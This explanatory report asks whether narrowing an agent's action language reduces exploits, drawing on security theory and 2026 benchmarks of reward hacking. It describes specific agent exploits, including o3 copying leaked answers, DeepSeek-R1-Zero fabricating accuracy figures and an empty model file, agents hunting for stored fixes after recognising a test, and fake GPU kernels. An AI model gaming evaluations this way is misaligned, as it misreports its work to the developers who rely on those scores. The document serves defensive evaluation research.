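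A restriction that removes mainly poor candidates speeds up the search for exploits. In the robot simulator with the missing walls, switching from the four-letter code to the relative code leaves fewer exploits, but a random search finds one sooner because no low-scoring programs remain.

These shares matter less if the search continues after its first good result. If exploit B scores higher than every honest solution, a long enough search is likely to end with B even when B makes up only 20% of the high scorers. B would look like a new exploit to the researchers, although it had been available from the start.

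A restriction can also affect which of the remaining candidates the search reaches. If small changes can lead to a legitimate solution only through programs that are now forbidden, the search may never find that solution, even though the language can still express it. The same can happen with an exploit, and counting the remaining candidates won't show which ones the search can no longer reach.

### When restriction works and when it redirects the search

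Removing a command eliminates an exploit when every version of the exploit needs that command and enough legitimate solutions don't. It works less well when other actions can produce the same effect. The disabled gripper is the clearest example, because the score depended on where the box went and the arm had other ways to get hold of it. To stop the arm from carrying the box, the researchers would have had to lock the fingers or check whether the box had left the table.

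Restrictions also tend to redirect the search when the score still rewards the wrong thing. GenProg's limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever. Similarly, if towers had been forbidden, Krcah's creatures could still have scored well by being tall in some other way. In such cases, repairing the score first makes more sense. The repair needs testing too, since it changes the value of every candidate and may reward exploits that the old score did not.

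Most of the fixes that worked in these cases changed the evaluator or the experiment's set-up and left the action language unchanged. Lehman and colleagues say that updating the score or forbidding certain behaviours eventually led GenProg to produce properly repaired programs, but they don't separate the effects of the two. The cases therefore give little direct evidence about how well restricting the action language works on its own.

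Before adopting a restriction, a designer could collect known honest solutions and exploits and count how many of each the restricted language can still express. If it keeps 90% of the honest solutions and 10% of the exploits, the odds of an exploit fall ninefold. This estimate covers only exploits the designer has already seen, and a single run may show only the highest-scoring one. It is safer to remove that exploit, run the search again and inspect the new high scorers, as the physicists did once with the carbon model before they gave up.

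## Why a small language can still produce unintended behaviour

A designer can't count undiscovered exploits, but computer security has a general account of where exploits come from. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) gives this account precise definitions. The definitions apply even to very small languages because they concern what the program behind a language can do, not how many commands the language has.

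### A turnstile with two extra states

Dullien starts with the machine the designer has in mind. It has a fixed set of states, and inputs move it from one state to another. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it. Pushing an unlocked turnstile lets one person through and locks it again, while pushing a locked one does nothing.

The program simulates this machine on a computer that has many more states than the design needs. Suppose the programmer stores the turnstile's state in a two-bit counter, which can hold 0 (locked), 1 (unlocked), 2 or 3. A coin sets the counter to 1. On a push, the program releases the arm unless the counter is 0, then subtracts 1 whether or not it released the arm. This is a mistake, because subtracting 1 from 0 makes the counter wrap round to 3.

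| Push, with no coin inserted | Counter before | What the turnstile does | Counter after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | Stays locked | 3 |
| 2nd | 3 | Lets someone through | 2 |
| 3rd | 2 | Lets someone through | 1 |
| 4th | 1 | Lets someone through | 0 |

Three people get through without paying. With an eight-bit counter, it would be 255.

Dullien divides the computer's states into three groups. "Sane" states represent a state of the intended machine, as 0 and 1 do here. Transitory states occur on the way from one sane state to another, such as the state after the arm releases but before the program subtracts 1. All other states, including 2 and 3, are "weird" states, which correspond to nothing in the design.

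A program in an unintended state keeps applying rules that the programmer wrote for intended states. Dullien calls this a weird machine. The program's ordinary inputs serve as its instructions, so anyone who can push the turnstile can program the weird machine. An exploit is a sequence of inputs that uses the weird machine to break a security property, which is a rule that always holds for the intended machine. For the turnstile, the rule is that no more people get through than have paid.

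Some unintended states don't break the rule. If the programmer corrected the subtraction but made each coin add 1, two coins would set the counter to 2 and let two people through. The design has no state in which the counter is 2, but both people have paid.

### Keeping inputs simple enough to check

In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) treat a program's valid inputs as a language with a grammar, an approach known as language-theoretic security, or LangSec. They argue that the designer should keep this language simple enough that a program can always decide whether an input is valid, and that the program should check the whole input before acting on any of it. Many programs instead spread their checks through the code, so they may act on part of an input before they find an error in it.

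A machine with a fixed number of states can check the simplest languages, such as sequences of coins and pushes. Nested brackets need a parser that can track how many are still open. *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (Momot, Bratus and colleagues, 2016) recommends going no further than deterministic context-free languages, which allow nesting but can still be parsed without guessing. An algorithm can decide whether two grammars for these languages accept exactly the same inputs, but no algorithm can do this for context-free languages in general.

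Two programs can interpret the same input differently. Sassaman and colleagues describe website certificates whose names had a null character in the middle. Some software read the whole name, but some browsers stopped at the null character. An authority could therefore issue a certificate for one site that a browser would accept for another.

Momot and colleagues reviewed 47 security flaws reported in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, between January 2015 and June 2016. They judged that LangSec practices would have prevented 35 of them. This is a rough estimate because they had to imagine how the library would have turned out if programmers had written it differently. They linked 13 flaws to scattered checks and 11 to code that kept processing invalid input, but none to an input language that was too complex. The survey is therefore better evidence for checking inputs fully than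 for keeping languages simple.

### Why some checks are impossible

Python is Turing-complete, which means it can express any computation given enough memory. A parser can decide whether a Python program follows the grammar, but no checker can decide for every program what it will do.

No checker can always tell whether a program would delete a file. If one existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes a file if the result is "no", and deletes nothing if the result is "yes", so the checker would be wrong either way. Rice's theorem extends this limit to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

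Sassaman and colleagues write that Turing-completeness makes it hopeless to validate inputs. That is true if "valid" means that a program behaves acceptably, but not if it means only that the program follows the grammar.

Designers can work around the limit in two ways. A checker can reject every program it can't prove safe, which also excludes some harmless ones. Alternatively, the system can refuse permission when a program tries to delete a file, without having to predict what the program will do. Access restrictions work this way, so they can be effective even when the language is Turing-complete.

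Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through all their states. But even one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states.

### Expressive power and reachable states

Sassaman and colleagues regard computing power as a privilege that designers should grant as sparingly as any other. Dullien disagrees about its importance. In a 2018 blog post, *Our misuse of "Turing completeness" and "weird machine" is harmful and confusing*, he argues that exploitation depends much more on which states an attacker can reach than on which computations the attacker can perform.

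The turnstile example supports this view. Its language has two words, and every sequence of them is valid, so even a perfect input check would accept the four pushes. By contrast, suppose an interpreter runs any program for up to a minute but passes on only a single digit. If the interpreter works as intended, its programs can do complicated calculations but can affect the rest of the system in only ten ways.

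Momot and colleagues describe an attack that used the Turing-complete language in TrueType fonts but did not require Turing-completeness. They take this as a reason to reduce a language's computational power to the minimum. It also supports Dullien's argument, because a language could lose its Turing-completeness and still be powerful enough for the attack.

Dullien's main example is a small server that stores up to 5,000 passwords, each with a secret, and reveals a secret to anyone who sends the right password. Dullien wrote two versions that accept the same inputs. One keeps the entries in a flat array and searches it from the start. The other uses linked lists, in which each entry contains the address of the next.

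The imagined attacker can pause the server at any moment and flip one bit of its memory, except in the first seven cells. In the linked version, one flip can make an address point to the wrong cell. The server then mistakes one kind of stored number for another, and the attacker can use this to get someone else's secret. In the flat version, a flip can change a password or a secret, but Dullien proves that it helps the attacker no more than about 10,000 extra requests would, which is almost no help when there are about 4.3 billion possible passwords.

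The input language was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. The data structure determined what the attacker could reach after the flip.

Both approaches treat an exploit as a program written in ordinary inputs and running on a machine that nobody meant to build. Sassaman and colleagues also accept that a correct parser doesn't make the rest of a system safe. They recommend writing down the grammar, keeping it simple and rejecting invalid inputs before doing anything else. Dullien recommends limiting what a program can do once something has gone wrong, preferably by detecting unintended states and stopping. He also warns against defences that block only one method of attack, because an attacker who finds another can use it repeatedly.

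A designer can follow both sets of advice. For the turnstile, only Dullien's would help, because there was nothing wrong with the inputs.

### A small language needs its own interpreter

Removing commands from an unchanged interpreter can't create exploits, but a new language needs a new parser and interpreter, which may have unintended states of their own. Every candidate a search runs also tests this code. If an unintended state leads to a high score, selection will favour the candidates that reach it, as it did with the aircraft-landing programs, even though nobody intends an attack.

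Security researchers already use automated search to find such faults. The programme of the *Twelfth LangSec Workshop* (2026) describes PickleFuzzer, which uses a grammar to generate data in pickle, a Python format for saving objects. It runs the data through three of Python's own pickle modules and compares their behaviour. It found 14 new discrepancies, four of which could help harmful files get past security scanners. A search over a small action language tests the language's interpreter in a similar way, but the search also has a score that can reward the faults it finds.

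Von Hippel and Miyazono (2025), in *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, apply the argument to language models that call tools. The parsers for these calls often grow one feature at a time, with little attention to security, and run alongside the main application without isolation. Von Hippel and Miyazono recommend forcing calls into a safe, predefined language or running the tools in a sandbox. Their evidence about current practice is thin, because it comes mostly from conversations and a survey of five start-up founders. But a schema for tool calls needs code to read it, and that code can have bugs.

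One way to define a safe language is to start from examples. *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), a longer report by Sassaman's group, describes Dejector, a tool that does this for database queries. It takes a set of queries known to be good and keeps only the grammar rules they use. Any query that passes has the same structure as one of the good ones. Dejector uses the database's own grammar, because a checker with a slightly different one might approve a query that the database parses differently.

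A designer could build an action language from known honest solutions in the same way. This would suit a routine task better than an open-ended search, which is supposed to find solutions that don't resemble the known ones.

### Proving that a restriction holds

The repaired turnstile subtracts 1 only when the counter isn't 0. It starts at 0, and there are only four cases to check:

| Counter | After a coin | After a push |
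|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every case ends at 0 or 1, so no sequence of inputs can reach 2 or 3. The arm releases only when the counter goes from 1 to 0, and only a coin can bring the counter back to 1. The arm therefore never releases more times than people insert coins.

This proof was possible because the design specifies the starting state, every transition and the rule to preserve. Proofs about larger systems need the same information, though a computer may have to check them. One example in the workshop programme is CBCL, a language for messages between AI agents. Agents can add vocabulary while they run, but all messages must stay within the deterministic context-free class. Its designer, O'Connor, used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to show that new vocabulary can't expand without limit, exceed its declared resource limits or change the core vocabulary.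 These guarantees don't prevent an agent from sending a valid order for the wrong goods.

### What a proof still assumes

The turnstile proof assumes that the hardware works. If a fault changes the counter from 0 to 1, someone gets through free, and a check for the values 2 and 3 won't detect the fault. A representation that stores "locked" as 00 and "unlocked" as 11 can help, because any single flipped bit gives 01 or 10, which the program can detect as an error, although two flipped bits could still change one valid state into the other.

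A proof also depends on software that it doesn't cover. AI agents wrote a version of the zlib compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports on 105 million automated tests of the library, run by another AI agent. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, but they found one in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. A calculation of memory size there wrapped round, much as the turnstile's counter did. The tests also crashed the library's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

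The proof checker is itself a program. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026), the proof was produced with AI assistance and exploited a bug in the kernel, the part of Lean that checks proofs. Lean's developers released a fix within days.

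A second checker would not necessarily have caught the problem. *The Lean Language Reference* (2026) notes that an independent checker called nanoda didn't have this bug but had an unrelated one, since fixed, and that Kumar showed how a single proof could exploit both. Another kernel bug found that month could be exploited only if malicious code ran in the same process as the kernel. According to Lean's release notes, it did not affect the recommended way of checking untrusted proofs.

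Two descriptions of the same function can also disagree. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a Lean text function whose compiled code gave a different answer from its logical definition. The firm used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions showed that the proof relied on the compiler; Lean's kernel was not at fault.

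These bugs give little reason to doubt ordinary proofs, because only unusual proofs written for the purpose exploited them. They matter more for a search that scores candidates by whether Lean accepts them, because such a search could be rewarded for finding another bug. However, the Collatz case doesn't show that a search would find one unaided. A comment on *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* says that Kumar used the bug deliberately to help launch a company.

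Finally, the designer has to prove the property that matters. The turnstile proof covers the number of times the arm releases, not the number of people who pass, so two people could still squeeze through on one coin. Similarly, a proof that Krcah's simulator had no unintended states would not have lowered the score of the tower that stood still.

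## Measured effects of restrictions on language-model agents

Several experiments from 2026 measure how often language-model agents exploit a test with and without a safeguard. Some restrict the agents' access, and others repair the evaluator so that it stops rewarding a known exploit. None of the controlled comparisons narrows the action language while keeping everything else the same.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

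*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on realistic computing jobs that left room for shortcuts. The jobs were running a data pipeline, tracing a fault through server logs, speeding up a program and rebuilding a dataset from fragments. Each had six steps, which agents did either separately or in a chain. The agents had Bash, Python and file tools but no internet connection, and each task had a 15-minute limit.

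A grader outside the sandbox recomputed the correct answer. Separately, fixed rules searched the log of commands and file operations for six types of exploit:

- reading leaked answers
- tampering with the scoring code
- faking or skipping required steps
- exploiting a loose format check or a proxy for the real goal
- writing code that handles only the visible tests
- disrupting the evaluation, for example by causing a timeout

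A run could count as both correct and an exploit. In one task, the agent had to find certain ID numbers in a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers in a nearby folder and copied them in two tool calls, while an honest solution takes about eight. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking script and found that the script never loaded the trained model. The agent then made up plausible accuracy figures and submitted an empty file as the model.

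Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman planted no extra weaknesses. The standard setup followed common practice by keeping scoring scripts and related files in folders the agent could read.

### What the hardening changed

Thaman then tested four safeguards, first one at a time and then together.

| Safeguard | Kind of intervention | Exploit rate | Reduction |
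|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.5% | |
| Reduced file access | Access restriction | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Hardened evaluation boundaries | Evaluator repair, with some access restriction | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| Step verification | Evaluator repair | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | Evaluator repair | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| All four | Both | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Reduced file access gave the agent only the files it needed for the current step. Hardened boundaries rejected any output that didn't fit a strict format and write-protected the scoring files. Step verification checked that each result came from the previous one. The last safeguard changed file names or added a random code that had to carry over from step to step, which made intermediate results harder to fake.

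The success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The agents kept Bash and Python throughout, so none of the improvement came from a narrower action language.

The safeguards stopped some of the same exploits. Their separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, which is more than the 6.5 available.

There is also weak evidence that agents didn't simply switch to other exploits. Reading leaked answers made up 24% of all exploits. If reduced file access had stopped only those, and agents had then found substitutes, the total would have fallen by less than 24%, but it fell by 36.9%. Hiding the checking scripts may also have made it harder to fake results that would pass. The comparison is rough because the 24% may come from a different mix of runs.

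Part of the fall may come from how the rules count exploits. Once the answer file is gone, no agent can read it, and the rules generally treat listing folders as harmless. An agent that looks for leaked answers and finds none may therefore count as honest.

### Longer chains and harder tasks

Exploits were rare in chains of one or two steps, and the rate rose moderately up to four steps. It jumped to an average of 8.1% at five steps, then levelled off or fell slightly in longer chains.

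Thaman attributes the jump to the tasks. In all four jobs, the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against something the agent can't see, such as hidden data, so the agent can't confirm its own work. This is plausible, but it means the experiment mixes the effect of length with that of a different kind of step. Chains of much smaller tasks showed a similar trend, with an average of 2.3% at length five. At each length, each model ran only five chains, or 65 across all models, so 8.1% would be about five chains.

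Harder versions of the tasks had larger files, more distractions and tighter limits, but the same opportunities to cheat. All 13 models cheated more often on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a low rate on easy tasks is weak evidence of a low rate on hard ones.

### Locking the evaluator or hiding the data

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested an evaluator repair and an access restriction separately. Their agents edited code that trained small machine-learning models. The repair calculated the score with a clean copy of the evaluator that the agent couldn't change. The access restriction stopped the training code from reading the test data.

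A scripted attack tried to change the evaluator and read the test data. Locking the evaluator always prevented the change but never stopped the attack from reading the data. Blocking access to the test data had the opposite effect, and both parts of the attack failed only when the two safeguards were used together.

When language models chose the edits, they changed the evaluator in half the runs but never tried to read the test data, even when the evaluator was locked. But the models were TinyLlama and a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 1.5, which are far weaker than current models and may not have discovered that they could read the test data.

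Even when the evaluator is locked, an agent can find exploits that need no tampering. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts such shortcuts in the data. In one task, each row belonged to an entity such as a user, and all of a user's values were shifted by an amount that was fixed for that user and couldn't be predicted from the other data. The same users appeared in the training set and the public test set, so an agent could do well on the public test by averaging each user's earlier values. This method failed on a hidden test with new users.

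Judges classified 57.1% of runs across three tasks as exploits, even though the evaluator was read-only. The rate was 82.5% on the task with repeated users. A language restriction would be a poor fit for that task because the exploit is a few lines of averaging, which ordinary data analysis also needs. Putting new users in the public test set would remove this exploit.

These runs may not all have been exploits, since half the agents were told only to get the best public score. However, the rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0% when the prompt warned against such shortcuts. Moving GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from their usual coding tools to a shared system, OpenCode, also had no significant effect. All of these systems let agents run code, so the result is weak evidence about agents restricted to narrower languages.

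### Blocking the internet

*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether agents switch exploits. The researchers gave three open models 300 software repairs from SWE-bench Multilingual, with and without internet access, and had a panel of language models sort the exploits by type. The published fix for each problem was available online, but the researchers had deleted later versions of the code from the agent's machine.

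The table gives the share of runs with a successful exploit.

| Model | Internet | Copied from the internet | Recalled from training | Any exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | On | 28.4% | 16.0% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Off | 0% | 25.2% | 25.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | On | 60.4% | 13.1% | 71.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Off | 0% | 23.4% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | On | 63.7% | 20.7% | 79.2% |
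| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Off | 0% | 33.9% | 34.0% |

Blocking the internet ended one exploit and made another more common, but the total still fell a lot. Attempts barely changed. Qwen tried some exploit in 90.1% of runs with the internet and 91.0% without it. With the internet blocked, it searched the local code history for a fix about twice as often.

On a second benchmark, DeepSWE, the restriction raised DeepSeek's rate of successful exploits from 17.4% to 24.0%, entirely because the model recalled more code from training. The share of tasks it solved with the help of an exploit stayed at 7.7%. For the other two models, successful exploits fell to zero.

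The figures for recalled code are the least reliable. On a sample of Qwen's runs without internet access, human reviewers agreed with the panel about successful exploits only 70% of the time. It is often hard to tell whether a model remembered a fix or worked it out.

Ludwig and colleagues also tried an instruction that listed the forbidden sources and warned that any solution using them would be discarded. On SWE-bench Multilingual, attempts to use these sources fell to between 9.4% and 14.2%, even with the internet on. But the judges detected recalled code by reading the agent's reasoning, so they could have missed cases where a model remembered a fix without mentioning it. Instructions also worked much less well in the experiment by Prasad and colleagues, so they are an unreliable substitute for restricting access.

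### Coding models in a sealed sandbox

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine models in a sandbox where the answer wasn't available. The 20 tasks were changes to Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, and each model tried each task three times. The sandbox had no internet connection and no later versions of the code. Gui also erased any deleted versions of the code, which Git, the version-control system, can keep in storage. The agents could read files but not change them.

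Nearly every model still looked for the answer. Gui sorted the attempts into three levels of severity:

- looking for later versions of the code, including online
- searching Git's internal storage for deleted versions
- searching the rest of the machine for another copy of the code or hidden tests

While working on a Linux networking bug, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the repository might still contain the fix. It looked for other copies of the source, later versions, deleted versions, a network connection and cached packages. When these searches failed, it wrote its own plan.

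Both MiniMax models made suspicious searches on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, while Kimi K2.7 did so on one. Claude Opus 4.8 did so on only one of all 20 tasks. For both Kimi K2.7 and Claude, that task was to fix a build failure, and Gui considers their searches of installed packages ordinary engineering.

The categories probably include other innocent searches. For example, listing installed source code counts as the most serious level, although a programmer might do it to understand a dependency. But Gui treats recalling a fix from training as honest, whereas Ludwig and colleagues count it as an exploit, so their rates can't be compared directly.

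Gui thinks the models learned to look for answers in training environments that leaked them. That would explain why they kept trying in a sealed sandbox, but the experiment included only models that had already been trained and had no comparison group in an ordinary sandbox.

### Attempts to restrict the language

The closest examples of language restrictions come from searches for faster GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The model is supposed to replace operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, with its own code. *Kevin* (2025) describes models that copied or called the PyTorch version instead. The developers eventually gave zero reward to any answer containing PyTorch's functional operators.

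Other exploits followed such rules in form, but their custom code did not do the required computation. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists a custom kernel that returned its input unchanged and another that the program never ran. *TritonRL* (2025) notes that syntax checks miss programs that leave the real computation to existing code.

Some exploits use only ordinary operations. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) describes programs that request GPU memory without clearing it. If that memory still holds the correct output from an earlier test, the program can pass without calculating every value. Programs need to request memory, so banning the command would make little sense. The developers kept the correct output in memory until the check was over, so the program couldn't be given that memory. These accounts describe problems and repairs during development,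 so they can't show how much the bans reduced exploits overall.

Even a tiny action language can allow violations. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave agents two tools, one for transferring money and one for writing a log. The rules capped transfers at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger ones. When asked to move $2,000, one agent made two transfers of $1,000. A limit on the total would have stopped this, while removing the transfer tool would have made the job impossible. The study compared having both tools with having none, so it doesn't measure the effect of a smaller action language. It also used older models.

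*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also found that leading models exploited the scoring in text versions of simple grid worlds. This shows that exploits can occur in small environments, but not whether they are rarer there than in larger ones.

Mak and colleagues came closest to comparing exploits across action representations when they tested five interfaces on the same office tasks. During development, agents with a shell took answers from evaluator scripts in the benchmark's public repository and read simulated coworkers' files instead of contacting them. The researchers blocked the repository and encrypted the files before the main runs. This was sensible for measuring performance, but it removed the exploits they could have counted. The tool catalogue also limited what agents could reach, so even a count of exploits would not have separated the effect of the action language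 from the effect of access.

### Survivors and substitutes

A lower total can hide very different changes. Suppose 1,000 runs contain 65 exploits before a restriction and 8 afterwards, which matches the rates that Thaman found. These invented figures show two ways it could happen:

| Exploit | Before | After, if the rest survived | After, if agents switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read leaked answers | 40 | 0 | 0 |
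| Changed the scoring code | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Faked an intermediate result | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Crashed the checker | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 65 | 8 | 8 |

In the first case, the restriction stopped two exploits and left the third as common as before. In the second, agents began to use an exploit that no one had seen. The totals are identical, but the designer would need a different repair in each case. Thaman reports exploit types for all runs combined but not for the hardened runs alone, so the remaining 0.8% could be old exploits that survived or new ones.

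An unfamiliar exploit may have been available to an agent all along. The models that Ludwig and colleagues tested could always recall code from training, but they did so more when the internet was off. Similarly, an agent in an ordinary sandbox might find a leaked fix at once and stop, so the log would never show the wider search it makes when the first attempt fails. The searches that Gui saw may be substitutes of this kind, but without a comparison group there's no way to tell how many agents would have made them anyway.

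Neither Thaman nor Ludwig and colleagues report an exploit that a restriction itself made possible, for example through a faulty parser.

### Short tasks, missed exploits and recognised tests

All these experiments are short compared with an open-ended search, where even a rare exploit has many chances to appear. If each candidate had an independent 0.8% chance of being an exploit, the chance of at least one would reach 98% after 500 candidates. At the original rate of 6.5%, that would take about 60 candidates.

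Real searches may be worse than this calculation suggests. *SpecBench* (2026) found that the gap between visible and hidden scores grew as agents made more rounds of improvement. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents that remembered earlier games tended to keep cheating once they had started.

The fixed rules used to detect exploits may also miss some. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had marked as honest and found no exploits, but a sample that small can't rule out exploits in nearly 6% of such runs. That is several times the 0.8% exploit rate that remained after hardening. Fixed rules are also most likely to miss new exploits.

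A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use because it suspects that someone is watching. DeepSeek's run on the networking bug suggests that it could also behave worse, since recognising the benchmark gave the model a reason to look for the stored answer. Thaman didn't mention evaluation in the prompt, but also didn't measure how often models guessed that they were being tested.

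### A comparison that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would give the same agents the same tasks and evaluator under several action languages, such as structured calls, programs limited to a catalogue of tools, Python and Bash. The agents would need to be able to reach the same files and services in every language. If they can open the scoring script with Bash, for example, the catalogue needs a file-reading tool that can open it too. Otherwise, the experiment would again measure the effect of restricting access.

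The evaluator should keep some known flaws, because a perfect one would leave no exploits to count. A logger outside the agent's control would record attempts and successes, and people would sort them by type without knowing which language the agent had used. The researchers should also try to rewrite each exploit found under Bash in the narrower languages. If a narrow language can express an exploit that its agents never used, the language made that exploit less likely but not impossible.

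Xu and colleagues' experiment is a good template. They ran three models ten times on each of 65 software problems under each of six interfaces with similar capabilities, for a total of 1,950 runs per interface. They measured success, consistency, exploration and cost, but not exploits.

Their scale would be about right. With 80% power and a 5% significance level, detecting a halving of the total exploit rate from 6.5% would take roughly 700 runs per language. Detecting a rise in one rare exploit from 0.5% to 1.5% would take about 1,550, and more if runs on the same task tend to give similar results. At the $5 to $50 per run that Thaman reports, 1,550 runs in each of four languages would cost about $31,000 to $310,000. A smaller study could show whether the total falls, but it would probably miss a rise in substitute exploits.
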